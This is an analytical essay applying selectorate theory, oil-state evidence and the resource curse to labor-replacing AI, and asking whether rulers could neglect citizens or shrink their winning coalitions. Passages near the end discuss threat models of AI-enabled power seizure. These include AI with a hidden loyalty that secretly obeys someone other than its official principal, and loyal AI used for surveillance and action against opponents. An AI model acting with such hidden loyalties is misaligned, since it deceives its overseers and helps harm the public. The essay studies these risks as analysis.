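A ruler's need for money can also change a government without any bargain. By 1789 the French monarchy was almost bankrupt. Louis XVI wanted new taxes, so he summoned the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners that had last met in 1614. The commoners declared themselves a National Assembly, and the revolution began.

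Bates and Lien say their model explains the limits of democracy as well as its origins, because in it, particular groups of owners can gain control over policy. The English Parliament of 1688 represented only a small part of the population. Most European countries extended the vote to people without property much later, and scholars often explain that extension by the fear of revolt rather than the need for taxes.

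By the same reasoning, AI companies would gain the influence that merchants once had if they became the main taxpayers. Hadshar's story about Apex AI is an example. The companies' bargaining power would depend on what they could move abroad. They might shift their profits to tax havens, as Carvalho warns, but a government can still tax or seize a data center inside its borders. In Bates and Lien's terms, an AI company with most of its machines in one country would have less bargaining power than one that could run its models anywhere.

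### Objections to the tax bargain

Boucoyannis (2015) argues in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* that representation emerged where the state was already strong, and that it began as a legal obligation, not a right. This is the most direct challenge to the usual account, in which weak rulers needed money and had to grant rights to get it. Only a powerful king could make important people attend his parliament, let alone pay taxes.

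Boucoyannis's *Kings as Judges* (2021) traces lasting parliaments to a ruler's ability to provide justice to different social groups and to tax the most powerful people in the country. The language of rights developed as these people responded to the obligations rulers placed on them.

According to *Medieval Institutions*, a post on the academic blog Broadstreet, at most a third of the English Parliament's meetings before 1350 were related to taxes. In the two decades before the Model Parliament of 1295, the share was only 15 percent. Parliament met regularly largely because people brought it legal business, whereas its French counterpart met only occasionally.

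This is strong evidence that Parliament did not originate solely from taxation, but weaker evidence against the claim that taxation later made it powerful. Parliament met to settle lawsuits in 1290, but it could still use the king's need for money against him in 1640.

*Window of Opportunity*, a study of war and the origins of parliaments, gives a more limited version of the tax bargain. Rulers who needed money for war invited townspeople to councils that only nobles had attended before, because bargaining with self-governing towns as a group was cheaper than the alternatives. Rulers had this reason to bargain from the time towns gained self-government until central bureaucracies were built to collect taxes. On this account, war alone should not have produced parliaments where rulers could collect taxes without towns and other intermediaries.

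Modern governments already have central bureaucracies, and most taxpayers have little chance of avoiding payment. If this account is right, the bargain that helped create parliaments may have ended long before AI, and something else has kept representative government going since. Mass taxation may still give voters some influence, since a government can't easily force millions of unwilling people to pay. But Moore, a political scientist who studies taxation in poor countries, warns that governments can tax by coercion, which damages their relations with citizens and makes bad government worse.

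Critics of North and Weingast dispute the English case too. They argue that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the protection of property improved sharply afterward. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) answers them by pointing to a different set of constitutional reforms.

Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, accepts that giving several groups a veto can make a government's promises more credible, but argues that this depends on whose interests those groups represent. In his model, some people own land and others own capital. A parliament of landowners may not reassure lenders if the landowners would rather not pay taxes to service the debt.

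Even if rulers' need for taxes did create representative government, losing that need wouldn't necessarily end it. France may be the best historical evidence that it could. In the fifteenth century, French kings gained a regular direct tax, the taille, that they could collect without the Estates General's approval. They summoned it less and less, and after 1614 they didn't summon it for 175 years.

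The Estates General had no regular schedule and no power to choose the king, so the king could get rid of it by not calling it. Voters in a modern democracy have elections at fixed times and can remove the government whether or not it needs their money, so a president who no longer needed taxpayers would still have to stop the next election.

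## AI revenue compared with oil revenue

Drago and Laine take much of their evidence from oil states, whose governments come closest today to being able to do without their people's taxes. Their series also has the clearest chain of citations from AI-risk writing back to selectorate theory, which runs through a study of why some oil-rich governments are generous and others are not.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) starts from two opposite predictions about rulers who live on oil. In rentier state theory, which grew out of studies of the Middle East, these rulers keep people quiet with generous welfare. In formal models, they neglect their citizens, because educated and healthy people add little to oil income and may be better able to challenge the ruler. These models include the 2009 work by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith mentioned earlier, which is the printed version of their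 2008 article.

Drago and Laine quote both expectations but side mostly with the second, so they take the term "rentier state" from a theory that predicts the opposite of what they fear. To explain why neglect is common, they quote a passage in which Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich regimes, other things being equal, to enrich a narrow elite and provide little welfare. Eibl and Hertog's next paragraph begins "This changes whenever elites face serious threats". Drago and Laine discuss threats of revolt later in the same chapter, so they haven't hidden this exception.

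The bigger problem is that the quoted expectation is an assumption. Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that their research design can't show whether unthreatened oil rulers provide less welfare than rulers without oil. Most earlier statistical studies do link resource wealth to worse health and schooling, but Eibl and Hertog point out that many of them mistakenly compare oil states with other countries that have the same income per person. Oil raises a country's measured income, so a poor country that strikes oil is compared with countries that grew rich in other ways, and its health and schooling look poor beside theirs. A few studies avoid this mistake, and they find that resources improve health and education.

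### What free revenue does in the model

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call income that doesn't depend on residents' work, such as oil money or foreign aid, "free resources". In their model, a leader with a small coalition keeps much of this income for herself, while a leader with a large coalition spends most of it on public goods.

The numerical example has 10,000 residents, all in the selectorate. Supporters have the square-root payoffs used earlier, √g + √z. A unit of public goods costs 200. Each resident produces √g, and tax takes half of that. Free revenue is 1,000, a tiny part of the budget.

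Suppose that the country finds oil and free revenue rises to 50,000. If nobody can revolt, a leader who needs 100 supporters raises public goods from about 286 units to 381 and has about 31,000 more for herself. One who needs 5,000 supporters raises public goods from about 611 to 1,017 and has less than 2,000 more for herself. (These amounts follow from the authors' functions, but they don't report them.)

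The autocrat uses most of the oil money in ways that don't benefit the public, but she doesn't cut public goods. In this model, she would cut them only if she faced a threat of revolt or lost the tax that people pay.

### When people might revolt

The 2008 article adds a revolutionary, who promises to replace the regime with one that needs the support of half the residents. People join him if they expect to gain more than they would lose by rebelling. Their expected gain depends on how much better off they would be after a revolution and how likely it is to succeed.

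Public goods make people more content, but they also help people organize, which raises the chance that a revolt succeeds. In the example, that chance is about 35 percent when the leader provides 233 units and about 96 percent when she provides 465.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that the threat of revolt is real when the leader needs between 39 and 662 supporters. If she needs fewer, a revolt is too likely to fail, and if she needs more, people already have enough public goods that a revolt would gain them little. Within the range, she can cut public goods to 233, which makes a revolt too risky, or raise them to 465, which makes it hardly worthwhile. She cuts them if she needs 494 supporters or fewer, and otherwise raises them. The table applies their functions to four leaders.

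| Supporters needed | Public goods if nobody can revolt | Public goods if people can revolt | What prevents a revolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 210 | 210 | It would probably fail |
| 100 | 286 | 233 | The leader makes success less likely |
| 600 | 458 | 465 | The leader makes people more content |
| 1,000 | 510 | 510 | People are content enough already |

The leader with 100 supporters keeps about 21,400 for herself if she cuts public goods and about 11,600 if she raises them. After a cut she has to give her supporters more private goods, but these also make them more loyal.

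Oil revenue makes a revolution more attractive, because the public sees little of the money now and would see much more of it under a democratic government. With free revenue of 50,000, the leader with 100 supporters has to either cut public goods to about 180 units or raise them to about 851. She cuts them and keeps about 52,000 instead of 17,000. In this model's explanation of the resource curse, the public ends up with fewer public goods than the 233 units it had before the oil, although the government is far richer.

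This model uses a single quantity, g, for all public goods, from clinics to newspapers, but a real ruler can open clinics while closing newspapers. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith partly separate these kinds of goods. They describe a ruler as either increasing public goods in general or suppressing coordination goods, such as newspapers, and expect suppression mainly from rulers with small coalitions and plenty of free revenue.

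### What their data show

To test the 2008 model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith built an index from each country's civil liberties rating, its number of radios, its general strikes and whether its government reported tax revenue. They chose these measures as signs of how easily people can organize. The data cover 108 countries between 1972 and 1994.

Oil or aid income worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a fall in the index of about a fifth of a standard deviation over five years where unrest was growing and the coalition was as small as the scale allows. Such income made no difference where the coalition was large. This fits the model, but the role of revolt is less clear than the role of money. The estimated effect of oil was at least as large when unrest was declining, although the model predicts no effect in that case. The results are also harder to interpret because general strikes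 count both as a coordination good and as a sign of unrest.

An endnote in the article matters more for the AI argument because it reports that measures of health, unlike the index, do not depend strongly on free revenue. So the article behind the claim of neglect has evidence about censorship and the freedom to organize, but very little about clinics, and it didn't test schools.

In their 2010 article on how long leaders last, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP cuts a small-coalition leader's risk of losing office by about half. The same amount of oil income cuts it by about a fifth, but this estimate loses statistical significance when they also include aid. Free revenue has no clear effect on the risk for leaders with large coalitions.

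They also compare press freedom with earthquakes, which no ruler can cause or prevent. In countries with the smallest coalitions, a serious earthquake raises the level of protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A move from an unfree press to a partly free one raises it slightly more. An autocrat who doesn't need a free press therefore has good reason to suppress it.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

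Eibl and Hertog introduce their puzzle by comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly over $8,000 a year. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109.

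Drago and Laine repeat this comparison, which is striking but weaker than it looks. Oman began exporting oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea produced very little until the 1990s, so for most of the period only Oman's government had oil money. Equatorial Guinea also spent the 1970s under Francisco Macías Nguema, who killed or drove out a large part of the population. The later years are better evidence of neglect, since Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa in 2010, after more than a decade of large oil revenues.

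Oman's own history is more informative because its government changed its policies while oil exports continued. Sultan Said, who ruled when the exports began, spent little of the money on his people. His 1968 budget allocated 75 percent to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He thought schools produced rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people".

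A revolt against Said began anyway, in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. In 1968 it became openly Marxist and aimed to take over the whole country. A second movement then began organizing in northern Oman. In July 1970, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Qaboos and the British believed that only development could prevent a revolution.

The new sultan, Qaboos, acted within days. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics rose from 13 to 29. Growing oil income paid for both welfare and the army, so Qaboos didn't have to choose between them. In 1975, he still spent 45 percent of a much larger budget on defense and security. British diplomats reported that the beginnings of civilian government were winning Dhofaris back, and by 1976 the army had defeated the rebels.

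In the 2008 model, a ruler with a small coalition, plenty of oil money and a restless public should cut public goods. Said behaved much as the model predicts and lost his throne, although to his son Qaboos and not to the rebels. Qaboos did the opposite and built clinics and schools. The clinics fit the theory easily, since they do little to help people organize. The schools are harder to explain, because rulers have often feared educated subjects. Eibl and Hertog suggest that schools can also teach obedience.

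### When oil money reaches the public

Oman might be a special case, so Eibl and Hertog tested their explanation on countries around the world. They used expert ratings to find when an organized mass movement began to pose a substantial threat to a regime. For each country where this happened, they combined data from countries without such a movement into a statistical stand-in that matched the country's earlier record, then compared the two over the next fifteen years.

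Oil-rich countries that faced a movement trying to take over the central government improved the most. Their secondary school enrollment was about 15 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, and access to health care and education became more equal. The same kind of threat had no consistent benefit in countries without oil, whose governments had less to spend on welfare after paying for more security. Separatist movements had no consistent benefit either, probably because separatists don't give up on independence in return for better schools.

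The enrollment result depends on only nine oil-rich countries. The overall pattern holds for left-wing movements but not for the small, mixed group of religious and far-right ones. A second statistical method gave broadly similar results, although primary school enrollment showed no clear pattern. The study is good evidence that some oil rulers share their wealth when they are afraid, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

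Repression also increased after every type of threat, in countries with and without oil, so rulers who provided welfare didn't become gentler. Oman's government, for example, was generous with hospitals but suppressed political freedom in the way Bueno de Mesquita and Smith predict.

How much a ruler shares may also matter. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that sharing a large portion of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but sharing a small portion can trigger it. They find that direct payments to people prevent conflict best. If the same were true of AI income, a token basic income might be worse for stability than none.

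### Norway

Norway gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil. Drago and Laine put its oil fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per resident. They accept that good government alone saved Norway from the resource curse, but they doubt that many countries could copy it. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials, working courts and a critical press.

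Selectorate theory easily explains Norway, because a government that needs the support of a large share of voters will spend free revenue on things voters want. Norway is therefore a counterexample to the blunt claim that governments neglect people whose taxes they don't need. It doesn't contradict Drago and Laine's fuller account, in which votes give governments a separate reason to care about people.

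Norway is still an imperfect guide to a country with labor-replacing AI. About 70 percent of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most Norwegians of working age have jobs and pay tax. Their votes and their taxes have always both given the government reason to look after them, so Norway can't show whether votes alone would be reason enough.

The figures in the series also raise a doubt about the warning sign that Drago and Laine propose, a government budget that comes to resemble those of resource-rich states. They report that the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, nearly the same share as Norway gets from oil. One country has among the best living standards in the world and the other has among the worst. The source of a government's money tells us little unless we also know whose support it needs. (They also mention $24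 trillion of Congolese minerals, but those are still in the ground and pay for nothing.)

### Whether oil harms democracy at all

Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy, even though *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) counts hundreds of studies of the political resource curse since 2001. Ross's review chapter, *Politics of the resource curse*, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer, but this effect seems to have appeared only after the 1970s.

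In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea that resource income makes countries less democratic. Earlier researchers had mostly compared oil states with other countries, which may differ from them in many ways. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and did not find that they became less democratic as their resource income grew.

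Their critics replied that they had treated the effect of oil as constant over two centuries. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit. Then many governments nationalized their oil industries and began collecting it themselves. More recently, other researchers have argued that a particular set of events in the Middle East and North Africa explains what looked like a worldwide effect.

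The claim that oil helps existing dictatorships survive is much better supported than the claim that it destroys established democracies. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This fits the results on leaders with large coalitions. The oil evidence suggests that AI income should worry people in autocracies more than people in working democracies.

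### Who would collect the money

Most governments would receive AI income by taxing companies. Many oil governments own the oil, or a company that pumps it, so the money reaches the ruler without passing through a private owner. If oil began to strengthen dictators because it was nationalized, then a resource helps a ruler only when her government collects most of the income. A president who taxed a powerful AI company would have less control over the money than a king who owned the wells, unless she nationalized the company or could tax it at will. Drago and Laine call the AI companies, not the governments, the new rentiers.

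Oil states also sell most of their oil abroad, so their revenue doesn't depend on whether their own citizens can buy it. An AI company might depend on customers at home, and a government that let them become destitute would then lose tax revenue. Drago and Laine reply that companies could trade mostly with one another and with governments, in energy, land, robots and computing power. That is possible, but until it happens, a government would, unlike an oil exporter, have a reason to keep money in people's hands.

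Most countries have no leading AI company to tax. If their workers lost their jobs to foreign AI, these countries could lose the taxes those workers paid without gaining any revenue from AI. They might come to depend on payments from the countries where the AI companies are based. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith treat foreign aid, like oil, as free revenue, so such payments could help autocrats stay in power even in countries where nobody owned any AI.

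### Workers and guards

A ruler funded by oil still needs engineers to run the wells, though many of them may be foreigners, and soldiers to protect him or her. In a newspaper article on the Arab uprisings, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a dictator's loyalists will do the unpleasant work of suppressing opposition only if she rewards them well. Eibl and Hertog add that repression can fail when members of the security forces defect, which is one reason a frightened ruler may prefer to pay for welfare.

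Loyal machines would remove that reason. A ruler in Qaboos's position could send drones to Dhofar without building the schools, so people whose ruler had been providing benefits to prevent revolt would be worse off. The 2008 model also implies that loyal machines might slightly help people whose ruler had cut public goods to keep them from organizing. The oil-rich leader with 100 supporters cut public goods from 381 units to 180 only because people might revolt. If machines made revolt hopeless, she could return to 381, the amount that keeps her supporters loyal at the lowest cost to herself.

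That small benefit assumes people still work. The main difference between AI and oil is that oil money, in the example, adds to the taxes people pay, while income from labor-replacing AI would replace them. If AI income replaced all the tax that the leader with 100 supporters collects, keeping her total revenue the same, she would provide only about 89 units of public goods. A revolt would then have about a 5 percent chance of success, so she would have little to fear from one even with human guards. The leader who needs 5,000 supporters would provide about 969 units, down from 1,017.

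These numbers come from one set of functions and are not forecasts. Still, they support Drago and Laine's claim that the intelligence curse could be worse than the resource curse, at least in an autocracy.

### Income that doesn't run out

Oil states have a reason to prepare for the day when oil is no longer profitable. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (Gengler, Shockley and Ewers, 2019) describes Middle Eastern oil producers introducing new taxes and cutting subsidies their citizens have received for generations. Drago and Laine cite Saudi Arabia, which has tried to build up other industries and reform its treatment of women at the same time. Rulers who expect to need productive citizens have a reason to educate them.

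Drago and Laine argue that AI would remove this pressure, since a country can't run out of AI. In the January version of the essay, Drago added that each new model would be more capable than the last and that the same few organizations would probably control it.

Selectorate theory gives another reason to worry about permanent income. A leader can pay her supporters less because she can also promise them future rewards, but that promise is worth less if they can see that the oil is running out. A leader with an endless source of income wouldn't have this problem.

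But AI revenue may not last even if the technology does, because rents depend on scarcity. If several companies offered equally good AI, competition could push prices down to the cost of running it and leave little profit to tax. A country could also lose its AI income if a foreign company built something better. A cautious ruler might therefore still want productive citizens as insurance, though they would offer little protection if AI could do everything they could.

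### Revolt and democracy as ways out

Drago and Laine's main doubts about revolt are that a ruler who gives in can return to repression and that AI would make revolt much harder. They add that the ruler's underlying incentives stay the same even while she pays for welfare.

Oman is evidence that a ruler may keep providing welfare after opposition fades. Its left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government has kept providing generous services since. Eibl and Hertog explain that welfare programs are hard to withdraw, partly because withdrawing them gives opponents something to unite around. This protects welfare only while the ruler fears a united opposition, so if surveillance and drones removed that fear, welfare would lose much of its protection. The case against relying on revolt therefore depends mostly on how well those technologies work.

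This is why Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. The oil evidence mostly supports them, although they may set the standard too high by treating Norway as the model. Norway's honest officials and large savings fund helped it manage its money well. In selectorate theory, a government will spend free revenue on the public as long as it needs a large coalition, even if it spends some of the money badly. Many more countries meet that condition than are governed as well as Norway, but they would have to keep meeting it after AI replaced their workers and soldiers.

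## What it takes to shrink a winning coalition

Democracies will keep spending AI income on the public only if their leaders still need a large coalition. The forecast that they will neglect the public therefore depends on AI shrinking the winning coalition (W). The basic selectorate game can't show that this would happen, because in that game a country's institutions fix W and the leader chooses only whom to reward and how much to spend.

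Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues work out who would want W, the size of the winning coalition, to change by asking how each group would alter the institutions if nobody could stop it. They call this a first step toward a theory of institutional change, which seems right, since wanting a smaller coalition isn't enough to produce one.

### Who wants a smaller coalition

A leader wants the winning coalition (W) to be small and the selectorate (S) to be large, because she then has few supporters to pay and many people who could replace them. Her favorite system is an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections, in which almost anyone has a tiny chance of joining the coalition.

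People outside the coalition receive only public goods, so they want a larger W and a smaller S. (This calculation leaves out what disenfranchised people would gain by entering the selectorate themselves, which many of them would surely want.)

Members of the coalition also want a small S, since it makes them harder to replace. A larger W both hurts and helps them. It divides the private goods among more people, but it also gives a defector a better chance of a lasting place under the next leader, so the current leader has to spend more to keep her supporters loyal. Dilution matters more in small coalitions, and the extra spending matters more in large ones.

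The table uses the functions from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 article, with 10,000 people in the selectorate and no threat of revolt. The payoffs are in the model's units.

| Supporters needed (W) | Payoff of a coalition member | Payoff of an outsider | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.3 | 13.9 | 23,800 |
| 100 | 25.7 | 16.9 | 20,500 |
| 377 | 24.3 | 20.2 | 14,100 |
| 1,000 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 7,900 |
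| 5,000 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 1,200 |

Outsiders do better and the leader does worse with each row down the table. Members' payoffs fall steeply at first, reach their lowest point at a coalition size of 377, and then rise slowly. Members who could be sure of keeping their places would therefore prefer a smaller coalition when theirs is below 377 and a larger one when it is above.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this curve to explain how a king and his court can come to disagree about the court's size. While the court is very small, both want to keep it small. If it grows past the turning point, the courtiers' private goods are so diluted that they gain from letting in more people, because the king then has to work harder for them, but the king still wants a small court. On this account, some of the pressure for wider government comes from people who already have a share of power.

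The right side of the curve matters most for a democracy. A coalition of 5,000 would have to shrink to about 127, or one member in forty, before the remaining members were better off than at the start. Some members of a large coalition could therefore gain from a purge, but only from one so large that almost all members would lose.

### Why supporters usually oppose a purge

Members of a small coalition may oppose shrinking it because they could lose their places. In the same example, suppose the leader needs 20 supporters and wants to need only 10. Each supporter's payoff is now 34.6. It would rise to 42.3 for those who stayed and fall to 13.9 for those who were dropped. With even odds of staying, a supporter could expect about 28, so he would oppose the purge. He would have to be about 73 percent sure of staying to support it.

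The leader can't easily reassure a supporter who fears being purged. If supporters know exactly how she ranks them, those at the bottom will defect as soon as they suspect a purge. If they don't know, she has a reason to tell each of them that he ranks near the top, so none of them should believe her. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that coalition members generally oppose purges, and that a leader who wants one has to present it as already done.

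Their example is Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq on July 16, 1979. Six days later he called the country's leading officials to a meeting, announced that he had discovered a plot and read out the names of 68 supposed plotters one by one. Armed guards escorted out those who were reluctant to leave. The people he hadn't named began to cheer once they realized they were safe. He had the meeting filmed and distributed the recording. Later, 22 of the accused were executed.

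If two members of a three-person junta help to remove the third, the weaker of the two may be removed next, so he has good reason to refuse. Zeilberger points to an opposite incentive. A ruler has to give insecure supporters more to keep their support, so a member who expects to survive a purge may tolerate or even encourage it. This incentive weakens as the coalition grows, because private goods matter less to its members.

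A threat of revolution can also weaken opposition to a purge. In the 2008 example, leaders with between 39 and 494 supporters all cut public goods to the same level when people might revolt. Outsiders therefore have no reason to defend a coalition of 300 against a leader who wants one of 100. The remaining supporters would also gain more from the purge than they would without the threat of revolution.

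### How coalitions have changed size

Coalitions can change size through reform, purge, coup or revolution. *Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2017) combines these in a single version of selectorate theory, along with shocks such as a leader's illness or an economic downturn.

Reform usually enlarges the coalition. A leader who fears an uprising may bring more people into it, so that she has to provide more public goods and people have less reason to rebel. A leader whose supporters think she is dying may do the same, because their loyalty is fading and her successor will face most of the drawbacks of the larger coalition.

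Leaders respond to disloyal supporters with purges, which make the coalition smaller. A coup replaces the leader but doesn't necessarily change how many supporters the next leader needs.

Revolutionaries promise a larger coalition, and they may mean it, but once in power they have the same reasons as any other leader to want a small one. *The Logic of Political Survival* attributes exceptions such as George Washington and Nelson Mandela to limits on what either could do alone. Thirteen colonies had won the American war together, and Mandela's movement had to negotiate with the government it was replacing.

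Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested part of this in their 2022 article, using data from about 160 countries. They first estimated each country's yearly risk of a revolution or coup from factors such as protests, economic growth, and the leader's health and time in office. They then measured how W changed between the year before and two years after.

Leaders of small and medium-sized coalitions tended to enlarge them when the risk of revolution was high, while leaders of medium-sized coalitions tended to shrink them when the risk of a coup was high. Actual coups and revolutions had no consistent effect once the analysis allowed the effect to vary with coalition size. The proposed explanation is that leaders respond to the risk before a coup or revolution happens.

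These results suggest that automation could shrink a coalition in a way the AI-risk texts discussed earlier don't mention. If machines made revolt hopeless but the leader's supporters could still stage a coup, she would have no reason to enlarge the coalition but would still have a reason to purge it.

The same study's findings are more reassuring about democracies. On a scale from 0 to 1, W typically changed by about 0.1 over three years in countries where it was around 0.4, but by only about 0.03 where it was around 0.8. The size of the largest coalitions barely changed in response to threats of either kind.

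There are two problems with applying this to AI. First, the estimated risks predict actual coups and revolutions poorly. The paper argues that this is expected, because leaders prevent the ones they can see coming. That may be true, but it makes the estimates hard to check. Second, the measure of W combines the independence of election monitors and opposition parties, the barriers to forming parties, and whether power passes through a family, an army or a single party, so a ruler could replace every soldier with a loyal robot without changing her country's score.

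### How automation could change the rule

An AI-risk writer who uses selectorate theory needs to explain how automation would change the rule for removing a leader. This is fairly straightforward for a regime where officers remove leaders by force, because machines that obey only the ruler take away the officers' means of doing so.

In a democracy, the number of people a leader needs to win an election differs from the number she needs to cancel one. Suppose a president needs 40 million votes to stay in office. To cancel the election, she might need only the soldiers, police, judges and officials whose cooperation would let her get away with it, perhaps tens of thousands of people. AI could greatly reduce that smaller number, but W, the size of the winning coalition, remains 40 million as long as the election goes ahead and the loser leaves office. If she cancels it and stays in power, her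 winning coalition becomes the people whose support she needs from then on.

So automation in a democracy may make a sudden fall in W more likely, but it doesn't reduce W gradually as machines take over jobs. Someone tracking only how many votes the government needs would see no warning before the fall.

Forethought describes several routes to such a seizure of power. Replacing staff with loyal AI fits selectorate theory best, because it removes people whose refusal could stop the leader. With AI that has a hidden loyalty, however, the sitting leader may be the victim. A president could believe that she no longer needed her generals and then discover that the AI that replaced them obeyed someone else. Forethought's other main worry is that a few people might have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. That would give them an advantage in skill, which the basic model leaves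 out.

Forethought also describes a slower route, in which an elected leader uses loyal AI in government for surveillance, propaganda and action against opponents. Elections might continue for some time, but it would gradually become harder to vote her out. This comes closest to a gradual fall in W, though the fall would result from her political decisions rather than from automation alone.

### Why the losers might not stop it

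A smaller coalition would leave most people worse off, and in a democracy they start with the power to vote the leader out. Anyone who argues that AI will shrink the coalition therefore also has to explain why the majority wouldn't use that power.

The simplest explanation of how a leader can shrink her winning coalition is that she takes its members by surprise. Saddam's officials could have united against him if they had known what he was planning, and a hidden loyalty in an AI system would be harder to notice than a plot among officials. A leader who acts by surprise also doesn't need her supporters' consent, so it matters less that she can't credibly promise them they will keep their places.

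People might also give up their power in pieces too small to fight over. In the 2008 example, if W falls from 5,000 to 2,500, the remaining members' payoffs fall from 25.2 to 25.0 and the dropped members' payoffs fall to 24.1. The leader's surplus rises from about 1,200 to 3,300, so she has far more reason to pursue the change than any one citizen has to resist it.

In the game, however, switching to a challenger takes no effort and brings no penalty, so even a small loss is enough reason to switch. A small loss can explain why people don't march in the streets, which is tiring and sometimes dangerous, but not why they wouldn't vote for a candidate who promised to reverse the change, unless they didn't notice it or cared more about other issues.

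People may also support automation for reasons that have nothing to do with the coalition. Forethought expects competition to push armies toward AI, and expects governments to adopt it partly to provide better services. Voters who want a stronger army or shorter queues might approve of each new system without voting to reduce their own power. I find this more plausible than voters knowingly accepting a smaller coalition, because the benefit of each system would be visible and the political risk uncertain.

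Rapid change could also make resistance harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and institutions would still need time to understand events and respond. It compares this to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A leader with a plan could benefit, especially if a legislature or court needed months to understand what she had done.

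However, the people who would lose from a smaller coalition may be strongest now. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have good reason to support protections while none of them knows who will end up in control. Supporters who can't tell whether they would survive a purge oppose it for the same reason. Once it becomes clear who controls the best systems, people who expect to be on the winning side have less reason to object. That is a reason to agree on limits early, though the agreement helps only if the eventual winner can't discard it.

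### Fear of revolt and the right to vote

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson are a better source than basic selectorate theory for the claim that weaker masses lose power. They see the spread of the vote as a concession to prevent unrest. Britain's Reform Act of 1832, for example, followed serious riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, had told Parliament that he wanted reform to prevent revolution.

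Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites gave people votes instead of just money because people can threaten a revolt only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war. The rich can promise to keep paying after the crisis, but once the danger has passed they have no reason to keep the promise. Giving people votes makes the promise more credible, because voters can then set taxes themselves.

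Suppose the rich can pay each poor person 10 per round, and all later rounds together count as much as the present one. A lasting democracy that paid 10 every round would be worth 20 to a poor person, and a revolt would be worth 15. Without votes, the rich pay only in rounds when the poor can threaten them. If the chance of such a threat in any later round is q, a promise from the rich is worth 10 + 10q during a crisis.

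If q is 0.6, the promise is worth 16 and money is enough to prevent a revolt. If q is 0.2, the promise is worth only 12, and the rich have to extend the vote. A movement that is always dangerous may therefore win welfare without democracy, while one dangerous only occasionally may win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this helps explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, developed a welfare state before full democracy.

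Machines that could defeat any uprising would reduce the value of a revolt. If that value fell from 15 to 11, the rich could prevent a revolt by offering money even when q was 0.2. If it fell to zero, they wouldn't need to offer money or votes. This argument is close to what many AI-risk writers claim, and it doesn't require treating workers as members of the winning coalition.

But a partial improvement in control could have the opposite effect. Suppose surveillance made crises rarer, reducing q from 0.6 to 0.2, without making a revolt less likely to succeed once a crisis came. The rich could then no longer satisfy people with promises of money, and the next crisis would end in democracy or revolution.

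The account also explains how people gain the vote better than how they lose it. The vote could reassure people in 1832 only because they expected to keep it after the danger passed. If elites could have taken it back then, it would have been no better than a promise of money. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a democracy falls when the rich can stage a coup and expect to gain from it. A coup is easier when the masses are too weak to fight back, but somebody still has to carry it out. For a country that is already democratic, AI-risk writers therefore still need something like Forethought's account.

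In their 2008 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that Acemoglu and Robinson's model does not allow a regime to buy off some of the poor and ignore the rest. They also object that its revolutionaries have no strategy and that the chance to rebel comes from outside the model. In selectorate theory, the leader can influence that chance by closing newspapers or making her supporters more loyal. In both theories, the threat of revolution can spread power more widely even when no revolution takes place.

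Other economists doubt that fear was the main reason for reform. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of the British elite wanted a wider franchise because it would push politicians away from patronage and toward useful public spending. This resembles the right side of the coalition members' curve. If Lizzeri and Persico are right, a population that can't revolt might still keep or even gain the vote, as long as enough powerful people benefited from good government.

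### A ruler who needs nobody

The most extreme forecasts describe a ruler with no human supporters. In the original toy example, the ruler provides W units of public goods, where W is the size of the winning coalition. Extending the example to W = 0 would suggest that she provides none and keeps all 1,000 units of revenue.

The step from one supporter to none, however, is unlike any earlier step. With W = 1 and a selectorate of 1,000, the ruler provides one unit of public goods, pays her supporter about 500 and keeps about 499. If nobody else could take the supporter's place, he could demand 999 and leave her with nothing. The last engineer who can switch off the machines might therefore be extremely expensive. Replacing him would deprive the public of only one unit of public goods, but the ruler would gain far more.

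The 2008 model doesn't work if W, the size of the winning coalition, is zero. A challenger has to win over at least one member of the leader's coalition, which is impossible if it has no members. The condition for the best mixture of public and private goods also requires dividing by W. Both problems reflect the theory's starting assumption that no ruler rules alone. A writer can argue that AI would make that assumption false, but then can't cite selectorate theory as predicting what a leader who rules alone would do.

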